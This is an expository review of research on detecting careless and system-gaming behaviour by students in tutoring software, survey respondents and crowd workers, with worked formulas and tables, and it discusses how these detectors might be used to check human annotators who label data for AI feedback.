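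### Why absorbed students look careless

A study in the Philippines found that careless students tended to be less bored, contrary to what one might expect. In Quezon City, 126 public high-school students aged 12 to 14 used the scatterplot tutor for 80 minutes. Two observers recorded each student's apparent state 24 times, choosing from a list that included boredom, confusion, frustration and "engaged concentration" (being absorbed in the work). The observers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54. The researchers averaged the slip probabilities of each student's errors to get a carelessness score.

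Students who were absorbed more often had higher carelessness scores. The correlation was 0.58 among the 62 students who used the ordinary tutor and 0.54 among the 64 who used a version with an animated character designed to discourage gaming. Boredom and confusion correlated negatively with carelessness in both groups, with coefficients between −0.32 and −0.38.

Fancsali reports a similar pattern in *Confounding Carelessness* (2015), using logs from 102 adults in an algebra course. Carelessness correlated at 0.75 with engaged concentration and at −0.74 with gaming. More careless learners also did better on the final exam, with a correlation of 0.56. Unlike in the Philippine result, carelessness correlated positively with confusion, at 0.48.

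The Philippine study is better evidence because people watched the students, whereas Fancsali had to infer concentration, gaming and carelessness from the same log. Some of the correlation between carelessness and gaming may also come from features that the two detectors share.

The link between concentration and carelessness has several possible explanations. An absorbed student may become overconfident. Students who know the material may work fast on purpose, because a mistake loses them only a few seconds. Both would be real effects of concentration on behaviour.

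However, at least part of the link comes from how researchers calculate the score. The slip model rarely calls an error careless unless the student seems to know the skill, so a student who is confused for the whole lesson can hardly get a high score. The score is also an average over errors, not a count of careless ones. A strong student who makes 4 errors, 3 of them slips, scores 0.75. A weak student who makes 40 errors, 10 of them slips, scores 0.25, despite making more than three times as many careless errors.

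### Two measures that disagree

In *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis* (2025), Zhang, Baker and colleagues compared the slip model with a measure that defines carelessness differently. They used logs from 181 middle-school students who played Decimal Point, a game about decimals. The students answered 16,649 questions and got 6,008 wrong on the first attempt. The slip model could score only 4,880 of these errors, because the last two questions on each skill don't have two later answers to check.

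Zhang and colleagues wanted a method that would also work when a question needs several skills at once. The slip model struggles with such questions because the next two may share only some of the skills. They therefore estimated knowledge by performance factor analysis, which counts a student's earlier right and wrong answers on each skill a question needs:

m = sum over skills of (β + γ × right answers + ρ × wrong answers)

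p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here β reflects how hard the skill is, γ and ρ are the weights of past successes and failures, and p is the predicted chance of a right answer. For instance, if a question needs one skill, with β = −0.2, γ = 0.3 and ρ = −0.1, a student with five right answers and one wrong answer on that skill has m = 1.2, so p is 0.77.

The researchers then fitted a model that predicts whether an answer is right from both p and the student's behaviour:

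log-odds of a right answer = b₀ + b₁p + ω

The term ω is a weighted sum of 17 features, including the time taken, how it compares with other students' times, and whether previous answers were right. Because the model already includes p, the weights in ω show how behaviour relates to success among students with the same estimated knowledge. For every wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of ω and converted it into a probability. An error gets a high carelessness score if the student behaved in a way that usually goes with wrong answers, whatever the student knew. A student who doesn't know a skill can therefore still count as careless under this measure, which is nearly impossible under the slip model.

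The two measures' scores had a correlation of −0.21, so errors that one rated as more careless tended to get lower ratings from the other. The table also includes a model trained to predict the slip probabilities from the same 17 features. "Confusion or frustration" is a single measure. Like the gaming measure, it came from an existing detector for the game.

| | Slip model | Model trained on slip labels | Behaviour, controlling for knowledge |
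|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with gaming | −0.86 | −0.84 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with confusion or frustration | −0.87 | −0.86 | 0.27 |
| Test just after the game | More careless students did better | More careless students did better | More careless students did worse |
| Test about a week later | More careless students did better | More careless students did better | No clear relationship |

The test analysis controls for students' estimated knowledge at the end of the game, so the slip model's positive result isn't simply due to careless students having higher knowledge estimates. But those estimates are imperfect, and the slip score may reflect some of the knowledge they miss.

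Nobody had judged whether any of the errors were careless, so the data can't show which measure is right, and both have problems. The slip score is so closely tied to gaming and confusion that it may mostly identify students who are doing well. The behavioural score hardly varies between errors, with most scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and a standard deviation of only 0.035.

ω probably also reflects things other than carelessness. Three of the 17 features describe the question, such as whether students type an answer or drag a slider, so an awkward question can make a careful student look careless. The weights for time are also hard to interpret, because taking more seconds lowered the predicted chance of a right answer, but being slow compared with other students on the same skill raised it.

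The disagreement also comes from different definitions of carelessness, not just from poor measurement. Psychologists who study carelessness with questionnaires treat it as a hurried, impulsive way of solving problems, and students who report more of it have lower grades. Researchers who use the slip model mean an error that the student had the knowledge to avoid. Good students make fewer errors, but a larger share of their errors will be of this kind. Both definitions are reasonable, but they identify different people as careless.

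### Careless annotators and disengaged ones

Developers who pay for AI feedback therefore need to decide which kind of person they want to find. An expert who checks facts in model answers might work quickly and make 4 errors in 100 questions, 3 of them slips. The slip model would give this person a high carelessness score despite the 96% accuracy, so removing annotators by that score could remove some of the best.

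The slip model can detect lapses by people who usually pay attention, but it would miss those who make no effort at all. Someone who never reads the questions and picks one of two options at random is right half the time, just like a conscientious person who knows nothing about the subject. With a guess rate of 0.5 and a slip rate of 0.1, two wrong answers lower a knowledge estimate from 0.8 to 0.14. The model would then attribute later errors mostly to ignorance.

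A model like Zhang and colleagues' targets disengagement more directly, since it can classify an error as careless even when the person seems to lack the relevant knowledge. But it still needs answers marked right or wrong for training, and its results in the decimals game were too weak to justify action against an individual.

Both methods start from an error, so they need questions with known answers. Someone must also tag each question with the skills it requires, and each skill needs several questions so that earlier answers are informative about later ones. The slip model is stricter because it needs two more answers on the same skill after every error it scores.

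In preference labelling, the nearest equivalent would be gold questions sorted by skill. If annotators aren't told whether they got a gold question right, they are unlikely to learn from it, so two right answers after an error might be better evidence than in a tutor that they already knew the skill when they made the error.

An annotator may see too few gold questions to separate careless errors from ignorance quickly. If one task in twenty is a gold question and the gold questions cover five skills equally, an annotator is tested on each skill about once every 100 tasks. After a single error, the developer would have to wait about 200 more tasks to get two more gold questions on the same skill before deciding whether the error was careless.

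## How tutoring detectors fare in new settings

Researchers have tested tutoring detectors on new students, lessons, programs, years and types of task, mostly to save money. Every new detector needs hundreds or thousands of hand-labelled clips, so one that worked in a new setting without changes would save most of that cost. Using a tutoring detector to check annotators would take it further from its training data than any of these tests did.

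### New students and new lessons

Baker and colleagues tested how well their scatterplot detector, which looks for students whose gaming goes with poor learning, transferred between students from 2003 and 2004. Both groups came from the same suburban schools near Pittsburgh, but the 2004 students gamed 88% more often, and a smaller share of the gamers learned poorly. A detector trained on the 2003 students distinguished harmful gamers from non-gamers with an AUC of 0.85 for those students and 0.76 for the 2004 students. When the detector was trained on the 2004 students instead, the AUC fell from 0.92 for those students to 0.77 for the 2003 students.

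These results are still well above chance. Distinguishing harmful gamers from harmless ones was harder, with the AUC falling from 0.96 to 0.69 in one direction and from 0.94 to 0.75 in the other. Some of the loss may have come from changes in how students gamed, since the researchers had seen them teach each other new methods.

Detector performance fell far more in a new lesson. Among the 2004 students, a detector trained on the scatterplot lesson had an AUC of 0.92 there but 0.55 in a geometry lesson on the surface area of solids. A detector trained on the geometry lesson had an AUC of 0.80 there and 0.53 on scatterplots. Neither did significantly better than chance in the other lesson.

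Observers noticed no difference in how students gamed the scatterplot and geometry lessons. In both, gaming involved errors and repeated quick actions, but these appeared differently in the logs, for example as errors on pop-up menus in one lesson and rapid help requests in the other. The six best predictors from the scatterplot lesson had an average correlation of only 0.06 with gaming in geometry, and the six best from geometry had an average correlation of 0.09 with gaming in the scatterplot lesson.

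A detector trained on both lessons worked in both, with AUCs of 0.82 and 0.77. But on the 2003 students in the scatterplot lesson its AUC was 0.54, compared with 0.77 for a detector trained on scatterplots alone. Overfitting is a plausible reason, because the fitting procedure selected from more than 350 terms (26 features, their squares and their pairwise combinations) using data from fewer than 200 students.

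Later detectors did better. Paquette and colleagues note that by 2008 researchers had built machine-learned detectors that worked across lessons of the same tutor. Training on more lessons seems to have helped.

### New tutoring systems

Paquette and colleagues took the expert's 13 patterns and the three hybrid models, all developed for the algebra tutor, and applied them unchanged to two other programs. One of these, the scatterplot lesson, runs on the same platform as the algebra tutor and has similar hints, error messages and worksheets. Two coders who had not worked on the algebra data labelled about 600 clips from the scatterplot lesson.

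ASSISTments is less similar. A student there can finish a problem with one right answer, and the program breaks the problem into steps only for those who get it wrong. The researchers therefore defined a clip as everything a student did on one problem, which could be a single action or more than fifty. Because 73% of clips had fewer than three actions, there was little opportunity for patterns two to four actions long to appear.

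The expert who had labelled the algebra clips also labelled two samples from ASSISTments. The first had the usual mix of clip lengths, and 18 of its 520 clips contained gaming. The second left out clips with fewer than four actions, and 46 of its 543 clips contained gaming. The table gives kappa, with AUC in brackets. Ranges span the values for the two scatterplot coders.

| Detector | Algebra tutor | Scatterplot lesson | ASSISTments, usual mix | ASSISTments, longer clips |
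|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's 13 patterns | 0.33 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Hybrid using new patterns | 0.48 (0.77) | 0.44 (0.80–0.82) | 0.08 (0.57) | 0.29 (0.69) |
| Hybrid using counts | 0.33 (0.88) | 0.35–0.36 (0.89) | 0.12 (0.89) | 0.16 (0.76) |
| Hybrid using both | 0.46 (0.90) | 0.43 (0.91–0.92) | 0.12 (0.89) | 0.25 (0.80) |

All four detectors worked on the scatterplot lesson, and the expert's patterns did better there than on the algebra tutor. All four did worse on ASSISTments. The hybrid with new patterns, which had the highest kappa on the algebra tutor, was close to useless on the usual mix of clips. Paquette and colleagues suspect that machine learning had fitted it too closely to the algebra tutor. The performance of the expert's patterns fell less, perhaps because they describe what the expert considers gaming rather than behavior that happened to predict it in one dataset.

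Two of the hybrids kept an AUC of 0.89 on the usual mix while their kappa fell to 0.12. They could still rank clips, but their yes-or-no decisions were poor. If such a detector flagged as many clips as the expert did, only about 5 in every 35 flags would be right. A new cut-off might help, and setting one takes fewer labels than training a new detector. However, the AUC probably overstates how well these detectors rank clips. Most clips in this sample are so short that they are easy to rank low, and the AUC falls to 0.76 and 0.80 on the longer ones.

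Building a detector for the new system doesn't guarantee a better one. Detectors designed for ASSISTments reached kappas of 0.18 in 2006 and 0.37 in 2013. The expert's patterns fall between them, at 0.26 on the two samples combined, although the three results come from different data.

### Detector rot

A detector can also fail in the program it was built for, because the program changes. Levin and colleagues call this detector rot, by analogy with old code that stops working as the systems around it change. A rotted detector is usually harder to notice than broken code because it still produces plausible numbers. Only fresh labels can reveal the problem, and they are expensive, so companies rarely refit gaming detectors.

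Between 2005 and 2021, the Cognitive Tutor changed from a Java program with several windows to a website. Its developers added a delay of a few seconds between hints, partly to stop students from rushing to the answer. In 2005, asking for any hint on a first attempt lowered the student's skill estimate, but by 2021 only asking for the last hint did. The developers also changed the list of misconceptions the program recognises.

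Levin and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the 2005 data and tested them on the 2021 data. XGBoost, the newest of the four, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The table gives AUCs.

| Model | Trained and tested on 2005 | Trained on 2005, tested on 2021 | Trained and tested on 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.716 | 0.738 |
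| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.509 | 0.929 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.398 | 0.879 |
| XGBoost | 0.763 | 0.333 | 0.921 |

The decision tree's performance hardly changed, but the random forest fell to chance and the other two models did worse than chance. Given one gaming clip and one ordinary clip from 2021, the old XGBoost model would rate the ordinary one more suspicious two times out of three.

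To find out why some detectors held up better than others, Levin and colleagues compared the features that mattered most in the best and the worst. The 2005 XGBoost model relied mostly on whether the tutoring program had classified each response as right, a known misconception, another error, or a hint. The decision tree used a wider range of features, including whether the student was trying a step for the first time and how well they knew the skill.

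Levin and colleagues suspect that the error categories changed meaning. As developers recognised more misconceptions, the program stopped recording some mistakes as "other" and recorded them as misconceptions instead. In 2005, an unusual error may have been a sign of guessing, while a common misconception may have been a sign of honest effort. If the 2021 program recorded a guesser's entries as misconceptions, the old model would treat them as honest mistakes, which could push its AUC below 0.5. But the researchers say their data can't show which change was responsible, since the interface, the lessons and the students had changed too.

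The decision tree's success is also less certain than its AUC of 0.716 suggests, because the 2021 data had only 31 gaming clips, which gives a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. The tree was stable, but it was not the best choice for 2021. The old data had 18,737 labelled clips, yet a random forest trained on the 594 new ones did better, reaching 0.929 on students it had not seen.

Lee and Heffernan's *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) also found that complex models hold up poorly over time. They studied a related kind of model, which predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They used ASSISTments data from five school years, starting in 2019–20, and tested each model only on the year it was trained on and later ones. Every model lost accuracy. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing was the most stable, while the AUC of a neural network that took individual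 exercises as input fell from about 0.95 to 0.77, with a sharp drop after one year.

Lee and Heffernan distinguish three changes that can cause such a decline. For a gaming detector, they would be:

- **Covariate shift:** the mix of behaviour in the log changes, for instance because new students work faster, but each kind of behaviour is as likely to be gaming as before.
- **Label shift:** gaming becomes more or less common but looks the same when it happens.
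- **Concept drift:** the same behaviour in the log becomes more or less likely to be gaming.

Concept drift is probably the hardest to handle, because the relationship the detector learned no longer holds. If Levin and colleagues are right about the error categories, their case is largely concept drift.

### New task formats

A detector can also fail because one program contains several kinds of task. Huang, Dang and colleagues, in *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* (2022), applied the 13 patterns to an algebra tutor with four task formats. Students typed an expression into a text box, filled in a table, chose descriptions of expressions from drop-down menus, or matched expressions to given descriptions.

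In the first experiment, with 129 students and 98,176 actions, the patterns flagged 18% of the average student's actions as gaming. In earlier tutors they had flagged 3.5% and 6.8%. The researchers then compared each student's share of flagged actions with how much the student had learned, measured as the share of the possible improvement between the first test and the last:

learning gain = (final score − first score) / (1 − first score)

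The correlation was −0.02. Because gaming is supposed to be a way to avoid learning, the researchers took this as evidence that the detector was measuring something other than gaming.

The menu tasks explain why gaming appeared to go with success. Each student used one of two versions of the tutor, and in both versions the patterns flagged many more actions on menu tasks than on other tasks. In the original version, menu tasks came in the later units. Students who were already good at algebra reached those units sooner, did more menu tasks and got more flags. They also had higher final scores. In a redesigned version that mixed the formats from the start, students with more flags learned less, with a correlation of −0.29.

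### Scoring students against the norm for the task

Huang and colleagues kept the 13 patterns but changed how they turned flags into a score for each student. They borrowed from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate ability while allowing for the difficulty of the questions. A student who gets hard questions right receives a higher estimate than one who gets the same number of easy questions right. Similarly, a flag should count for more on a task where few students are flagged than on a task where flags are common.

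The researchers fitted a mixed-effects model, which combines effects shared by everyone with a separate term for each student:

log-odds that an action is flagged = θ + format + first score + (first score × format) + practice + (practice × format)

gaming tendency = exp(θ)

Practice is the number of tasks the student has already had in that format. The terms in brackets allow prior knowledge and practice to matter more in some formats than in others. θ is the student's own tendency to be flagged more or less often than other students in the same situation. A tendency of 1 is typical, and a tendency of 2 doubles the typical odds of a flag.

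With the fitted values from the first experiment, a typical student with average prior knowledge and practice has about a 3% chance of a flag on a table action, 11% on a text box, 12% on a reversed menu and 27% on an ordinary menu. Suppose one such student takes 100 actions on ordinary menus and gets 27 flags, while another takes 100 on tables and gets 10. The raw detector would rate the first student as the heavier gamer. Under the model, the first student's tendency is about 1, and the second's is about 4. (The fitted figure would be somewhat closer to 1, because mixed-effects models pull individual estimates towards the average.)

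The researchers compared the two scores in three experiments. The table shows each score's correlation with learning gain, which should be clearly negative for a useful gaming score.

| Experiment | Students | Raw share of flags | Gaming tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2019, both versions | 129 | −0.02 | −0.18 |
| Original tutor | 69 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Redesigned tutor | 60 | −0.29 | −0.41 |
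| Spring 2020, both versions | 222 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Original tutor | 106 | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| Redesigned tutor | 116 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Autumn 2021, both versions | 99 | −0.29 | −0.36 |
| Original tutor | 46 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Redesigned tutor | 53 | −0.52 | −0.48 |

The new score had the stronger negative correlation in eight of the nine comparisons. The later experiments are better evidence than the first, because Huang and colleagues used the 2019 data to develop the model and checked each version by its correlation with learning. The improvement is modest, and a correlation of −0.2 is too weak to identify individuals, although it may be enough to compare groups.

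The repair greatly changed the comparison between groups. According to the raw flags, the redesigned tutor increased gaming by 2 percentage points in 2019 and reduced it by 9 in 2020, and both effects were statistically significant. Neither effect was significant with the new score. In 2020, the two menu formats accounted for 31% of actions in the original tutor and 6% in the redesigned one, so gaming probably appeared to fall because the redesigned tutor had fewer menus.

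The researchers also tried to repair the flags. For the original tutor, they dropped any pattern that was associated with better learning in a given format, which strengthened the 2019 correlation from −0.02 to −0.23. This is weak evidence because they chose and tested the patterns using the same students' learning.

In their 2023 follow-up, Huang and colleagues tested whether the new score was consistent for the same student across formats. They randomly split each student's formats into two halves and compared the student's gaming levels in each. Across the three experiments, the correlations between halves were −0.20, 0.06 and 0.11 for the raw flags, so a student's level in one half barely predicted their level in the other. The correlations for the new score were 0.24, 0.25 and 0.32.

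Splitting each student's work into an earlier and a later half gave the opposite result. The raw flags had correlations of 0.41 to 0.50 between halves, and the new score had correlations of 0.32 to 0.35. Students may have met similar formats in both halves, which would make the raw flags look consistent even if the students' tendency to game was not. Even so, a gaming tendency with correlations of about 0.3 is fairly unstable, and a company that judged people by it would make many mistakes.

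The method can also miss gaming when it is common, because it treats the average behaviour on a task as normal. If most people game a task, someone who games it as much as everyone else gets an ordinary score. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour have the same weakness. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest such detectors in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* as a way to avoid hand-labelling, which they say makes current detectors hard to apply to new samples. They take the idea from security research on poisoned training data but explore it only qualitatively. Such a detector might find the only student who is guessing, but it could also flag an unusually diligent one.

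### How task design affects gaming

The menu tasks are one example of how heavily the amount of gaming depends on the task. Huang and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Baker in which differences between lessons explained more than three times as much of the variation in gaming as differences between students. The average rate of gaming was above 20% in 31% of the lessons, and it reached 40% in three lessons. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) reports that the frequency of the expert's 13 patterns also differed more between learning environments than between groups of students.

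The 2009 analysis of 22 algebra lessons, in which lesson features explained 56% of the variation, deserves some caution because the researchers started with 79 features, and with so few lessons, some will fit well by luck. *Math Content Readability, Student Reading Ability, and Behavior* (Khanna, Mathieu and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the 2009 researchers grouped the features into six factors, only one significantly predicted gaming, and it explained 29% of the variation. *Erratum for Educational Software Features that Encourage and Discourage "Gaming the System"* (Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues) also reverses the original paper's finding that students gamed more in lessons without story problems. Students in those lessons gamed less than the amount of text would predict.

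Muldner and colleagues found that differences between students explained more of the variation than differences between problems, but the two together explained 61%, more than either did alone.

All these studies compare existing lessons, which differ in many ways at once, whereas an experiment can change one thing at a time. Khanna and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which 8,036 students got either the original version of a seventh-grade lesson or one that its developers had rewritten to be easier to read. Among stronger readers, the rewrite reduced detected gaming from 8.4% to 7.6%, a statistically significant but very small effect. Among the weakest quarter of readers, it made no difference to detected gaming, even though those who got the rewrite mastered the lesson at a 13% higher rate and took 30% less time.

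The weakest readers therefore learned more, but the detector flagged them no less often. They may have kept gaming the system, or the detector may have been flagging more useful behavior, such as asking for hints to get past a difficult sentence. Khanna and colleagues raise the second possibility and suggest observing these students more closely.

The same question applies to their observational results. Among 3,361 middle-school students in Massachusetts, those with lower predicted reading ability tended to have more detected gaming (a correlation of −0.35). But the prediction was based on each student's performance in an introductory lesson, and it builds on an earlier measure that just counts errors and hint requests in that lesson. Gaming detectors also use errors and hint requests, so a student who gamed the introductory lesson could have been mistaken for a weak reader.

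The detector also flagged 19% of activity in lessons with a lot of text and 15% in other lessons. Coders had found gaming in only 5.2% of the 2021 clips from the same program. The Massachusetts students may have gamed about three times as much as the students in those clips. But Levin and colleagues, who developed the detector, trained their models on data in which half the clips were gaming, and a model trained that way will flag too many clips unless someone adjusts its cut-off. Without hand-labelled clips from Massachusetts, nobody can tell how many of the flags were right.

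## Detectors for survey respondents and crowd workers

Most tutoring detectors work only when the right answers are known. Questions about opinions have no right answers, so survey researchers use response times and odd patterns of answers to look for careless respondents instead. Crowd workers, who do short online tasks such as tagging images, resemble AI annotators in how they are paid. Employers usually pay them by the task, so a worker who hurries earns more per hour.

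### Fast answers and repeated answers

Some surveys include a question that any attentive person should answer the same way, such as whether they agree that "All my friends are aliens". It works like a gold question, but it isn't fully reliable. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which some people gave an unexpected answer even after reading the question aloud. Using many such questions can also confuse attentive people.

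Response times need no extra questions. In 2005, Wise and Kong proposed a measure called response-time effort, which is the share of items on which a person took at least a minimum plausible time:

response-time effort = items answered no faster than the threshold / all items

Suppose someone rates five statements about science on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
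|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Answer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Survey researchers have suggested that an attentive answer takes at least 2 seconds. Only items 3 and 5 took that long, so this person's response-time effort is 2/5, or 0.4. With a more cautious threshold of 1 second, the score would be 1, the maximum.

Some items take longer to read than others, so researchers often set a response-time threshold for each item instead of a single threshold for all of them. They may estimate the item's reading time or look for a separate cluster of very fast answers.

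Wise and Gao (2017) note in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* that response-time effort is meant for items where people choose from a list and must answer before moving on. The preference task that de Langis and colleagues logged fits that description, but red teaming does not.

A fast answer can come from time pressure as well as disengagement. In high-stakes exams, people often guess rapidly because they are running out of time. When a test has no consequences, rapid guesses are scattered throughout it and are more likely to come from disengagement. An annotator who speeds up just before a deadline may therefore need more time rather than a warning.

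Other checks use only the answers. The long-string index is the longest run of identical answers, which is 3 in the example. The even–odd index is the correlation between a person's answers to the odd-numbered and even-numbered items on the same scale, averaged over several scales. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a person's whole set of answers lies from the average, allowing for how the items usually vary together.

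| Method | Careless answers it can find | Careless answers it misses | Attentive people it may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response-time effort | Fast answers in any pattern | Answers given slowly, for instance while watching television | Fast readers and people with firm opinions |
| Long-string index | The same answer all the way down | Random answers; diagonal lines such as 1, 2, 3, 4 | People who feel the same about every item |
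| Even–odd index | Random answers | The same answer all the way down | People whose opinions differ from item to item |
| Mahalanobis distance | Random answers spread over the whole scale | Random answers near the middle | People with unusual opinions |

Each check misses some careless people, so researchers often apply several in turn and remove anyone who fails even one. This catches more careless people, but each added check also wrongly flags some careful ones.

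### Splitting answers into attentive and careless

Ulitzsch and colleagues use a mixture model instead of setting a separate cut-off for each check. They treat the data as a mix of attentive and careless answers, and estimate what each kind looks like. They assume that a person can be attentive on one screen of a survey and careless on the next, but doesn't switch within a screen.

For an attentive answer, the model predicts the response time like this:

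ln(time) ~ Normal(β − τ − γd, σ_A²)

β is the time the item usually takes (on a log scale), and τ is the person's speed. The distance d is large when the person's opinion lies far from the middle of the item's scale, and γ reflects how much faster people answer when they are sure. The model also predicts which answer an attentive person will choose, given their opinions.

For a careless answer, neither the person nor the item matters:

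ln(time) ~ Normal(β_C, σ_C²)

probability of choosing answer k = κ_k

The values κ_k are the same for everyone and combine all kinds of careless answering, so researchers don't have to specify in advance whether careless people answer at random or repeat the same answer.

Finally, the model estimates how likely a person is to be attentive on a screen:

P(attentive) = exp(ψ − ι) / (1 + exp(ψ − ι))

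Here ψ is the person's general attentiveness, and ι is higher for screens where people tend to be careless, such as those late in a long survey.

Bayes' rule combines these parts. If c is the share of screens answered carelessly, and C and A are the likelihoods of the observed data under carelessness and attention, then

P(careless) = cC / [cC + (1 − c)A]

In the five-item example, suppose careless answers typically take 1.5 seconds, attentive ones take 4, and ln(time) has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. The five response times are then about 96 times more likely from a careless person than from an attentive one. If 6% of screens are careless, the probability that this one is careless is 0.06 × 96 / (0.06 × 96 + 0.94), or 86%. If the answers themselves are four times more likely from an attentive person with consistent opinions than from a careless one, the probability falls to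 60%.

The person's usual speed can matter even more. If this person's attentive answers typically take 3 seconds instead of 4, the probability based on the times alone drops from 86% to 18%. The model can estimate someone's speed from other screens, but it would have little data for a new respondent.

The model assumes that careless answers are, on average, no slower than attentive ones. It allows their response times to overlap, so it can sometimes identify a slow careless answer from the options chosen. But it would probably miss many people who answer slowly because they are distracted. Ulitzsch and colleagues also point out that it doesn't cover half-hearted answers, where people read the item but put little thought into a reply that still partly reflects their opinion. Such answers are probably common in preference labelling, since an annotator can often pick the better answer after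 skimming both.

### How many people are careless?

Ulitzsch and colleagues applied the model to data from 2,847 students in Germany who took part in PISA 2015, an international study of 15-year-olds. The students answered seven items about environmental issues on one screen and five about enjoying science on another. The model classified 6.3% of all answers as careless, with 8.0% on the seven-item screen and 3.9% on the five-item screen.

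The researchers then applied three checks in turn: average response time, long strings and Mahalanobis distance. They flagged 282 students (9.9%) using strict standards for calling someone careless, such as an average under 1 second per item, and 650 (22.8%) using looser ones, such as an average under 2 seconds. The reported rate of carelessness therefore depended heavily on the cut-offs. These figures can't show which method was most accurate, because nobody had independently established which students were careless.

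Estimates of carelessness were up to twice as high when the researchers used average times for a whole screen instead of a time for each item. In a simulation where 5% of the answers were careless, the estimate from whole-screen times was 9.4%. A platform that records only the total time per task may therefore overestimate carelessness.

Even the separate item times did not always distinguish careless answers from attentive ones. On the second item of the seven-item screen, attentive answers typically took about twice as long as careless ones. By the last item, the model estimated no difference, apparently because attentive students had sped up. The researchers also had to remove 29 response times longer than 90 seconds before they could fit the model.

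### Clicks, scrolling and typing

Survey researchers mostly detect carelessness from response times and answers, but logs of crowd work can also show what a worker does in the browser. In *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011), Rzeszotarski and Kittur recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling, mouse movements and window changes on Mechanical Turk. They trained models to predict work quality from summaries of each log, such as total scrolling and the number of different characters typed.

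| Task | Submissions | People | Measure of quality | Correlation between predicted and actual quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick the nouns in a list of 40 words | 185 | 21 | Share of words marked correctly | 0.33 |
| Write three to five tags for each of four images | 114 | 52 | Average rating by two people | 0.59 |
| Read a passage and answer nine questions | 63 | 45 | Number of right answers | 0.26 |

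The reading task is the closest to preference labelling, but the logs predicted its results worst. The correlation was 0.26, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores. Some careful behaviour also looked lazy in the logs. Many people who did well on the written-reply question pasted text from the passage, so their logs showed no typing delays.

Yes-or-no predictions looked better. For the noun task, the researchers set a pass mark of 80%, which 116 of the 185 submissions reached. A decision tree predicted which submissions passed with 83% accuracy and a kappa of 0.61. But two of its three features were the number of clicks and the number of boxes used, which almost reveal the answers. Only about 11 words in each list were nouns, so someone who ticked nothing would score 73% and fail. Without those two features, accuracy fell to 78% and kappa to 0.53.

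For the image task, two raters judged 17 of the 114 submissions to be cheating. A model that used only the number of different characters typed and the total time reached 93% accuracy, with a kappa of 0.66. Labeling every submission as not cheating would have been 85% accurate. The number of different characters also partly reflects the finished work, since workers who write fewer tags usually type fewer different characters, so an employer could get much of that information by looking at the tags.

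Adding each worker's identity to the model improved its predictions far more than the log did. In the noun task, it raised the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy from 0.33 to 0.89. The 21 workers made about nine submissions each, and their quality was fairly consistent, so the model could learn how accurate each person usually was. This only works if the employer has already checked some of a worker's submissions. In that case, a log is worth collecting only if it improves on predictions based on those checks.

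### Estimating error rates from labels alone

Employers can estimate a worker's accuracy without logs or gold questions if several workers label the same items. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose three people judge whether web pages are relevant to a search. They make mistakes independently, and each is equally accurate on relevant and irrelevant pages. Two people with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

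agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which can be rearranged as

(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1

If the first person agrees with the second on 74% of pages and with the third on 58%, and the second and third agree on 56%, doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. If a is the first person's accuracy, (2a − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12, or 0.64. Assuming this person does better than chance, a is 0.9. The same calculation gives accuracies of 0.8 for the second person and 0.6 for the third.

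The Dawid and Skene model doesn't assume that people are equally accurate on both kinds of page. For each worker, it estimates a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of every label for every true answer. It begins by treating the majority vote as the truth and estimating the matrices from that. It then uses the matrices to recalculate the probable true answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The second step uses this formula:

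P(true answer) ∝ (share of items with that answer) × (product over workers of P(worker's label | that answer))

If half of all pages are relevant, and the first person above calls a page irrelevant but the second and third call it relevant, the odds that it is relevant are (0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4), or 0.67. That is a probability of 40%, so the most accurate person's judgment outweighs the other two.

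The model gives no weight to someone who picks labels at random or always gives the same one, because their labels are equally likely whatever the true answer is. It can therefore discount many careless workers without data on how they worked. It can't distinguish carelessness from lack of skill as the cause of a high error rate, but that matters less if the employer only wants accurate labels.

The method fails when people's mistakes are not independent. *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020) describes forecasters who copy the crowd's prediction. They agree with everyone else and would look reliable, although they add no information. Annotators who all paste their tasks into the same chatbot would cause the same problem.

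The model is also harder to apply to preferences because it assumes that every item has one true answer. It would estimate a high error rate for someone with unusual but sincere tastes and give their labels less weight.

### Judging search results

In relevance judging, as in preference labelling, people read a text and record an opinion about it. Kazai and Zitouni (2016) logged the behaviour of crowd workers and experts on this task in *Quality Management in Crowdsourcing using Gold Judges Behavior*, and used the experts' behaviour to train a classifier to detect poor work. *Behavior-Based Evaluation Of Crowd Worker Quality* (Kazai, Kim and colleagues, 2015), a Microsoft patent application, describes a related system that sends workers a behaviour logger with each task.

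Trained judges' logs give a detector examples of careful work, which are otherwise hard to identify. But trained judges also have different skills and experience from crowd workers, so a classifier that learns from their logs could mistake inexperience for carelessness. For example, a careful beginner may scroll back to the instructions more often than a trained judge. The method also requires the judges to do the task in the same logged interface as the crowd workers, which costs more than using relevance labels the judges have already produced.

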